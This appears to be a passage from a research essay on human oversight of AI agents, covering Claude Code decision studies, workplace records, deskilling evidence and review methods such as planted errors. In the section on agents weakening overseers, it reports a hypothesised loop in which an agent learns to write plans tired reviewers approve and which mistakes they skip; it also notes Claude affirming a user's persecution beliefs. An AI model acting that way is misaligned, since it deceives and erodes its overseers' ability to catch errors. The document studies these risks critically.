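The most detailed records of who decides what come from software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent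 of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

In Anthropic's summary, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But an execution decision can matter as much as a planning one. Suppose the clinic manager has the agent build a web page where patients book appointments, and she decides that it should offer only weekday slots. The agent then makes a seemingly technical decision that the page will release a slot if the patient doesn't confirm within ten minutes, which could make slower patients lose their appointments.

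A planning decision credited to the user may also have started with the agent. If the agent proposes text reminders and the manager replies "yes, texts", the classifier could credit her with the decision because she gave the instruction. Even a perfect classifier couldn't show what she would have said if the agent had proposed phone calls. Researchers can find that out only by varying the proposal, as Anthropic did in its trial with analysts, where the agent's preference usually determined the choice. The classifier also lists only decisions that come up in the session, so if nobody mentions patients who can't read English, leaving them out doesn't count as a decision.

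The 70 per cent figure therefore measures who expressed the decision, and it probably overstates how much of the planning users did independently. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since Claude may be credited with choosing a programming language when it only followed the one in the user's existing files.

In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude responded to each with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions itself.

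Users with more expertise got more work from each prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. By this measure, an accountant who has never written code can be an expert if she specifies the rules her program must enforce and notices when it breaks one. Claude typically took five actions and produced 600 words in response to a novice's prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

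Much of that gap probably reflects the kind of work experts bring. After the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this comes to about 41 per cent more actions and 63 per cent more output. Before adjustment, actions more than doubled and output quintupled from novice to expert.

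People who know more leave more to the agent, but they may still control more of the result. A precise instruction can settle many things at once, so an expert may control more with one prompt than a novice does with five. The expert also has more output to check. Four prompts that each produce 3,200 words would give her nearly 13,000 words, or about an hour's reading. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

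Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as code that passed its tests. This was true of 15 per cent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices gave up without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else.

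Claude judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcript, which weakens these results. If an agent misunderstands a task and the user gets confused, the user may look like a novice because the session went badly. Anthropic also could not tell whether anyone used the code afterwards.

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

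Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each action and start watching for problems. This is plausible, and it could be an improvement, because someone who lets the agent run and stops it twice for good reasons may have more control than someone who approves 40 actions in a row without reading them. But the records don't show how much anyone read. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more willing from the start to let it run without checking each action.

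Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the drop doesn't prove that staff became careless. But if staff had also begun to miss more errors, these figures would not reveal it unless the errors came to light within the session.

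The agent's median run lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user can easily wait 45 seconds and look at the result. During a 45-minute run, she will probably do something else, and a button to interrupt the agent is of little use if she isn't watching.

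### Asking for advice and handing over tasks

Coding agents are a small part of how people use AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and outside economists, found that only about 4 per cent of messages concerned programming. The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. In about 49 per cent, the user was "asking", or seeking information or advice. In 40 per cent, the user was "doing", or wanting the model to produce something, such as an email or a plan. The remaining 11 per cent were neither. Among messages about work, "doing" made up about 56 per cent.

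"Asking" is closer to what an adviser does, but people can hand over more of a decision when they request a finished product, such as the clinic's protocol, because the assistant also chooses which options to leave out.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, divides conversations into "automation" and "augmentation". A conversation counts as augmentation if the user works with Claude, for example by revising a text with it or asking it to explain something. Unlike in research on performance, the term does not imply that the result is better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52 per cent of conversations in a November 2025 sample counted as augmentation.

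That headline is too strong, because the index measures how people converse with Claude, and oversight often happens elsewhere. Asking Claude to explain a choice of drug counts as augmentation because the user is learning, even if she accepts everything it tells her and oversees nothing. Another user might hand over a whole report, which counts as automation, and then spend an afternoon checking it on paper.

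Businesses that build Claude into their own software through an API more often use it to automate tasks, while people in the chat application tend to go back and forth with it, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. This difference may affect results. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in the same November data, Claude's success rate through the API fell to 50 per cent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In the chat application, it would fall that far only on tasks of about 19 hours.

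Anthropic's researchers attribute this gap to users correcting Claude as they go. If they are right, people who stay in the conversation contribute a lot. But chat users also choose which tasks to bring, and may avoid those Claude handles badly or break them into smaller tasks first. Claude has also improved since then, so the hour figures are out of date even if the gap remains.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her own values, or lead her to act against those values. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her. In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user seemed to send word for word.

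Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, although they were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Even at that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases daily. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. A company that trained its assistant to please users could therefore make the problem worse, and a clinic that judged an assistant by its staff's satisfaction could miss it. However, the study measured risk from the text alone, and a person who sends Claude's message unchanged may do so because it expresses exactly what she wanted to say.

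### Inside Anthropic

Workplace records can show what happened around the conversation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined the company's usage data with employment records, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. It found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agent hours had only just overtaken human hours in March, even though that count also included agents working autonomously.

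Agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a human to reply. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can do.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the company doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour for a sensible answer may be more useful than one that gets a hasty answer at once. The reading time is an estimate based on the average length of the agents' output, and nobody timed employees as they read. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives much higher reading times from the same research, of 35 hours a week for sales staff, 43 for finance and 424 for engineers and researchers, but on any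 of these figures nobody reads all the output.

Employees may not need to check all of an agent's work, because they can often judge a spreadsheet by its totals and a program by whether it runs. But someone has to choose which parts to check. When people have time to study fewer decisions, agents make more of them, as in the model of authority under scarce attention.

Anthropic's employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents and summarise what they do. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Such tools can direct a person's attention where it is needed, but they can also become another adviser whose omissions she doesn't see. An engineer in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) compares supervising agents to looking after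 several children who all demand equal attention. If every agent presents its question as equally urgent, the person has to work out which one matters before she can answer it.

More decisions may also go to groups of people. The median Anthropic employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and Infobae reports that the company links this to a need to validate decisions that one person used to make alone. If so, faster agents led people to consult one another more. But Anthropic's workforce tripled in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, and growing companies hold more meetings with or without AI.

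Financial Express reports that engineers submitted about 5.1 times as many code changes in May 2026 as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared how often coworkers later deleted, reversed or removed AI-written and human-written code because of bugs, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but those measures count an error only after somebody has found it. If staff review each change less closely because there are five times as many, some errors will take longer to appear in the figures.

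An outside professor at Drexel University, commenting in Inc. Russia, suggests that after an AI system has worked reliably for months, its users may learn that checking rarely changes the result.

Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff know the product well, can ask its developers about it, and work for a company that profits when others adopt it. Two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists, and they caution that much of what the company does can't be replicated across the economy.

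### Fifty-eight customers

A month later, *Working with AI* (2026) looked at companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American businesses, including law firms, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. They sorted close to 300 uses of AI by how much value each brought and how much the business had to change to get it. All the businesses were Anthropic's customers, so the study leaves out firms that tried Claude and stopped using it.

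Checking AI output was one of the main obstacles. According to Inc. Russia, interviewees mentioned the amount of output to check 49 times, resistance from employees 43 times, the need for expert review or testing 42 times, and regulators only four times. In 5 per cent of the uses, checking cancelled out the time AI had saved.

One company in the study expected AI to let it hire 90 per cent fewer people to process applications than it had planned. But employees still spent more than ten minutes checking some applications, when management thought two minutes was enough. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can check 48 applications at ten minutes each, or 240 at two minutes each.

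Managers might see the extra eight minutes as resistance, and Inc. Russia links the episode to fear of layoffs. Reviewers could also need that time to check properly. Comparing how many errors they catch in two minutes and in ten would show whether they do, but the interviews don't include those figures. Whoever sets the two-minute limit decides how much oversight the company will have, perhaps without realizing it.

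Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a company that wanted to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered giving them gift cards to comply. Five companies said they had pushed out employees who refused to use AI tools. Refusing a tool is different from rejecting its advice in a particular case, but workers may not be sure their managers see the difference. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, also reports that staff can feel watched when leaders push AI on them. Employees who feel watched, like Penda's clinicians when the company ranked them, have a reason to go along with a doubtful recommendation.

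The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose varied companies rather than a representative sample. They also relied mostly on what people told them about the benefits, and a manager who had championed an expensive AI project would have good reason to describe it favorably.

### What developers will let the machine be

Many of these arrangements begin with the people who design the software. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they decide whether to build a language model into a product. The researchers drew the distinction between "tool" and "teammate" from how participants described their decisions, rather than introducing it themselves, and interviewed 15 participants again to refine it.

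Participants were mostly comfortable when the model made suggestions and a named person decided. Their companies could then review its output under existing rules and treat its errors as the limitations of a tool. Participants became hesitant when the model contributed to the judgement, because nobody could say clearly who was responsible for the result. Some teams added review steps or narrowed the model's task until the model looked more like a tool. Others gave up on using the model, even when they thought it would perform well.

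They did value the model as a kind of teammate for brainstorming, where its ideas were provisional and a person would make the final judgement. This fits the argument that one system can be a tool in one task and a partner in another. It also suggests that, for these companies, the model's acceptable role depended on responsibility at least as much as on ability. One engineer credited the breakthrough to "making the role clearer", not to a better model.

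A clear role on paper may not match what happens in use. Most developers would probably call Claude Code a tool, because a person starts each session and owns the result, yet it makes about 80 per cent of the execution decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues studied how people reason before release, and did not observe whether the reviewers those people planned for had enough time or knowledge to do the job.

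People who agree that humans should stay in control may want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two new Reddit communities about AI agents. In the community for people who run their own agents, control meant permissions, spending limits and a way to undo mistakes. In the other, which discussed a social network for agents, control had more to do with who was responsible for agents' posts and whether anyone should take them seriously. The data cover only the first days of both communities. The difference still matters to a clinic, because a spending limit would stop an agent from booking 20 temporary nurses but wouldn't keep doctors from mistaking a protocol it wrote for their colleague's work.

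### What people say they check

Researchers can use surveys to ask about checks that leave no trace in usage records. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

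The first figure could include an employee who only once sent an AI-written lunch invitation without reading it, so it doesn't mean that people skip the check two-thirds of the time. The second figure could be too low, because people can report only the mistakes they know about, and those who never check will discover fewer.

People may also misjudge how much AI influenced them, as the trial with analysts suggested, so survey answers about influence are weaker evidence than records of what people did. Asking whether they opened the original data is probably better, since people can remember that, though some will be embarrassed to admit they didn't.

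Records of use and workplace studies can seem to conflict when they measure different things. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, most of whom said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent of their work. Yet in the later records, Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions. The records mostly cover other people, and an engineer could let Claude write every line of a program without considering the work fully delegated, because she intended to read the code. Neither her survey answer nor a record of the code would show how carefully she read it.

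The engineers also said they tended to delegate work that was easy to verify. That rule is sensible, and it suits software unusually well because a programmer can run tests, compare a new version with the old one, and restore the old one if something breaks. Software also dominates the use of AI agents, so most of what researchers know about supervising them comes from a job in which many mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed. People in other professions did nearly as well with Claude Code, reaching verified success in 29 per cent of sessions that produced code, compared with 34 per cent for software workers, but they were still working on code. The clinic manager could test her booking page in an afternoon by making a few appointments and checking whether they appear in the calendar. She has no such test for the antibiotic protocol, and if a patient takes the wrong drug, that can't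 be reversed.

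## Studies of skill and of ways to keep human review effective

The clinic can't test an antibiotic protocol the way a programmer tests code, so it needs a doctor who can tell a good protocol from a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt that such people will stay available. She argued that designers automate most of a job and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate, including rare emergencies. The operator then spends the day watching a machine, which is exhausting, and stops practising the skills an emergency requires. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training than before.

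Her argument covers both experienced people, who may lose a skill they had, and beginners, who may never acquire it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) says medical educators call the second problem "never-skilling".

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning by Sánchez (2026), reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,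 according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet.

AI may not have caused the fall. The researchers used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so different patients or busier clinics in the second period could also have lowered detection. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. An unusually high rate is often partly luck, so it tends to drop in the next period with or without AI. This could explain why rates fell most at those centres, but it could explain the overall fall only if luck had raised the average of all four.

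A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

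| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less when software was also looking for polyps. Doctors might keep that habit for a while after they stop using the software. Even a temporary loss would matter if the software failed, because the doctors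 who had to work without it would have been using it until then.

The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the true change could be a fall almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

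### Learning a new skill with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the group with AI and 67 per cent for the group without it. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when reviewing an AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

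Results varied greatly with how people used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
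| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who gave it the whole task, and scored 26 points higher. But these groups are very small, and the programmers who chose to ask questions may already have been more curious or more able.

The average difference between the AI and no-AI groups is better evidence because the researchers assigned participants to the groups at random. It still reflects only what people remembered minutes after a short task. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so participants had little reason to learn the library. Someone who expected to use the library for a year might have asked the chatbot more questions.

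A longer study, described in the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, had a similar result over three months of training in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 per cent, while those who got help only when the system provided it improved by 64 per cent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so this second result is less conclusive.

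AI can also help people learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in a class that used active learning. The tutor's designers made sure students completed the reasoning steps themselves.

Finished work doesn't reveal whether a person has used AI alongside practice or instead of it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and checked who reached two international contests that ban AI. The results suggest that qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and excluded those who used it as a substitute. If so, an employer who wants to know whether a junior doctor can judge a protocol should ask her to assess one without AI.

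Nobody knows how much skill people are losing in ordinary work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't show what those people learned.

### Missing errors after a series of direct answers

A reviewer can keep her skill and still miss an error because she has stopped looking. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research comparing assistants that give direct answers with assistants that help people deliberate. People relied more on the direct answers over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

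This could be a loss of attention rather than ability. Someone who has seen 30 right answers in a row has a good reason to check the next one less carefully. Researchers could tell which it is by warning participants that an error is coming. Participants who then find it still have the skill. This matters to employers because a break or a reminder may restore attention, while a lost skill requires practice. Spatola's article gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how serious the problem is, but his advice to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use is sensible either way.

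### Whether AI agents weaken the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do her own work while approving the agent's actions and anticipating their possible effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than she can read them, and asks for approval so often that she stops reading the requests. She also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

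Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the output. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, training on her approval makes the next version better at writing plans that tired users approve. An agent could even learn which mistakes people tend not to check for. The loop is plausible, but their position paper does not demonstrate it. The paper's evidence that AI use weakens thinking includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and an early brain-activity study of essay writing.

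The paper proposes that developers let an agent do routine work freely and save approval requests for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. It proposes that employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, drop output targets that penalise careful reading, and avoid choosing a reviewer who benefits when the AI's work gets approved. Mitchell and colleagues prefer to combine several measures, partly because breaks and outside audits still work when the reviewer's own judgement has declined.

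They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is in progress. They add that better explanations and logs won't be enough, because understanding them requires the skills that AI use weakens.

A stronger objection is that some skills aren't worth keeping. If a system is reliable and somebody checks it in other ways, it may do no more harm for a worker to lose the skill than for most people to be unable to calculate square roots by hand. Even Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the details of code will matter less. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of those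 who had it and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who didn't. A clinic with such software could reasonably decide not to train its nurses to read retinal photographs.

But somebody has to check whether the software is still reliable. Sánchez also cites a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent check found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Researchers need a way to identify sepsis patients without the model to do such a check. So a health system may need fewer people with a particular skill, but it still needs some.

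An employer therefore has to decide for each skill whether staff should keep it. The case for letting a skill lapse is good when outsiders have measured the system on that exact task and its failures show up in time to correct them. An antibiotic protocol from a general-purpose assistant meets neither condition.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor writes down her own choice before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't influence that choice, and her employer can later compare the two. The best trial of this practice, Everett and colleagues' study of diagnosis, found no significant difference between having doctors answer first and showing them the AI's answer first. But the AI was wrong too rarely to test whether answering first protects doctors from its errors.

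Deciding first also takes a lot of time, because the doctor has to do the whole job herself. At 12 minutes a case, 200 cases would take 40 hours. A quicker method is to show people a short prompt that makes them think before they approve something. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two such prompts on people who reviewed an AI writing assistant's plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. People who got a prompt about the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether there was an error. Those who got a "what if" prompt did worse than people with no prompt, so an employer should test a prompt before imposing it on everyone.

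### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Explanations appear to add little to the benefit of AI advice, even though they should help a reviewer see where the reasoning fails. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on choices between fixed options. People who got AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any support, but only 0.09 better than people who got the same kind of advice unexplained. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations would add less than one point.

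Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The explanations in Haag's review identified influential inputs, gave similar cases, or showed what would have changed the prediction. The review therefore provides little evidence about the paragraphs of explanation that a language model writes.

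Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance when they are easier to check than the task is to do, and when people have a reason to check them. By that standard, the clinic's assistant should link each dose to the line in the official guideline that supports it. A doctor can check that line in half a minute, while checking a page of argument for the dose could take longer than looking the dose up. Berger and colleagues' re-examination of the laboratory evidence suggested that feedback may also make explanations more useful.

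Showing people an AI's confidence can make its wrong answers more convincing, even though it is meant to tell them when to look harder. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that, on items the AI got wrong, raters who saw its judgement and confidence were significantly less accurate than unaided raters. Accuracy was lower still when raters also saw its evidence and reasoning. If unaided raters got 70 per cent of these items right, the estimates imply about 62 per cent for raters who saw the judgement and confidence, and 55 per cent for those who also saw the evidence and reasoning. These figures exclude items the AI got right, where assistance may well have helped. A clinic might benefit more from the AI's confidence by using it to choose which cases a doctor sees and hiding it from her until she has decided.

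### Hearing the case for both options

In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, the agent argued for only one of two reasonable options. An assistant that argued for both would at least show people that they had a choice. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could offer alternatives at important points instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Anthropic's trial comes closest to testing this remedy, but it shows only why the remedy might be needed.

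The remedy suits judgement calls better than questions of fact. A doctor who reads good arguments for prescribing at once and for waiting two days can decide which arguments matter more for her patients. But if she needs to know whether a child's dose is 50 or 500 milligrams, a well-written argument for the wrong figure could only do harm. The assistant would have to tell the two kinds of question apart, and readers would have about twice as much to read.

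### Sending cases to a person or a machine

A clinic can also give people only the cases where their judgement is likely to help. The best test of this is the Swedish breast screening trial, in which AI determined how many radiologists read each image. Screening with AI found more cancers and required less reading by radiologists.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains why selective checking can work better than asking people to check everything. As an AI makes fewer errors, keeping people vigilant costs an employer more. If the AI's strengths and weaknesses are predictable, people can concentrate on the tasks it does poorly, though with a general-purpose assistant somebody first has to find out which tasks those are.

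Routing can also bring back Bainbridge's problem, because the machine handles the ordinary cases and leaves the difficult ones to people. A young radiologist learns what is abnormal partly by seeing thousands of normal images. A hospital could still give her some routine cases, but this would use up part of the time that routing saved.

### Planting errors

An employer usually can't tell whether a reviewer approved 50 recommendations because they were right or because she didn't read them. If a colleague secretly inserts some recommendations with known errors, the share the reviewer catches measures her vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining, but they don't test the idea.

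The measurement needs many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and somebody has to make sure that none reaches a patient. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff for other purposes. Penalties for missed errors can also make reviewers too ready to object, so the clinic should count how many correct recommendations they reject.

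### Practising without AI

Regular unaided work most directly addresses Bainbridge's concern, but researchers have hardly tested whether it keeps experienced reviewers competent. The learning experiments show that people often learn more when AI does less of the thinking for them. The Norwegian trial is consistent with doctors recovering their skills when they work without AI, but it found no loss of skill in the first place. General instruction about AI is unlikely to replace practice. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had training in AI literacy.

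Practising without AI can harm patients if the AI is useful. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, for example, found polyps more often with AI than before they had it. Doctors can avoid this harm by practising on old cases with known outcomes, which also gives them feedback. They may still need supervision, because 35 per cent of the people asked to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, and about 25 per cent in the second, used it anyway.

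### A review plan for 200 recommendations a week

In an invented example, the clinic's assistant makes 200 recommendations a week, and a doctor has ten hours to review them. She could spend three minutes on each, or she could do a full 12-minute check on only 50. In 12 minutes she has time to read the patient's record, write down her own choice and compare it with the assistant's.

The clinic estimates from a month of trial checks that 12 of the 200 recommendations are wrong and that half of the errors concern drugs. Suppose a glance catches 25 per cent of errors and a full check catches 80 per cent. The plan is to fully check every drug recommendation and a random sample of the others.

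| Recommendation | Number | Errors | Full checks in the plan | Found by a glance at all 200 | Found by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 30 | 6 | 30 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Follow-up of test results | 50 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Appointment times | 120 | 3 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Total | 200 | 12 | 45 | 3 | 5.4 |

The 45 checks take nine hours. The doctor spends the last hour on two planted errors, which she can't tell apart from the other cases, and on three old cases that she works through without AI.

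The plan finds almost twice as many errors as glancing at everything, and more than three times as many errors about drugs. The improvement comes from choosing the right cases, because fully checking 50 cases at random would find only 2.4 errors, fewer than glancing at all 200 would. The plan also gives the doctor fewer chances to overturn correct recommendations. If she overturns 2 per cent of those she looks at, glancing at all 200 adds nearly four mistakes but removes only three, while the plan adds about one.

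These results depend on the assumptions. If glancing caught 45 per cent of errors, it would find as many as the plan, although it would still miss more of the errors about drugs. If the errors were spread evenly over all 200 recommendations, the plan would find only 2.2 of them, fewer than glancing would. The clinic therefore has to keep checking that it is right about where the risk lies.

The random checks on test results and appointments are meant to detect a change in the error rate. If the doctor spent that time, and the last hour, on more follow-up recommendations, she would find about 0.4 more errors a week but would never learn that the appointment advice had got worse. After ten weeks she will have checked 50 appointments, and should have found about one error if the clinic's estimate is right, or about six if the error rate has risen to 15 per cent.

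She will also have seen 20 planted errors by then. If she has caught only eight, her true catch rate is probably between 19 and 64 per cent, well below the 80 per cent the plan assumes. The clinic could then split her ten hours into shorter sessions or give some of the drug checks to a second doctor.

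## Court cases, laws and studies of blame

Even a good review plan lets some errors through. Suppose the clinic's protocol contains a wrong dose for children, the doctor who checks it overlooks the error, and a child becomes seriously ill. The developer never saw the protocol, the manager couldn't judge it, and the doctor missed one number in a long document. Some writers on AI worry that nobody in such a case had enough control to deserve the blame. Others worry that the doctor will get all the blame because she was the last person to handle the protocol.

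### When nobody had enough control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they can control. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, a machine's operating instructions describe what it will do, and a user who follows them accepts responsibility for the result.

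Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement. In his example, a lift in an office tower keeps adjusting its own program to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its program since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*. He doesn't think society can realistically be expected to give up such machines, and he doubts that traditional ideas of responsibility can close the gap.

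He considers having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea in a footnote. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Employers have since found many reasons to use both, such as speed, so the clinic has a doctor to check its protocol. That doesn't settle whether she has enough control to deserve the blame.

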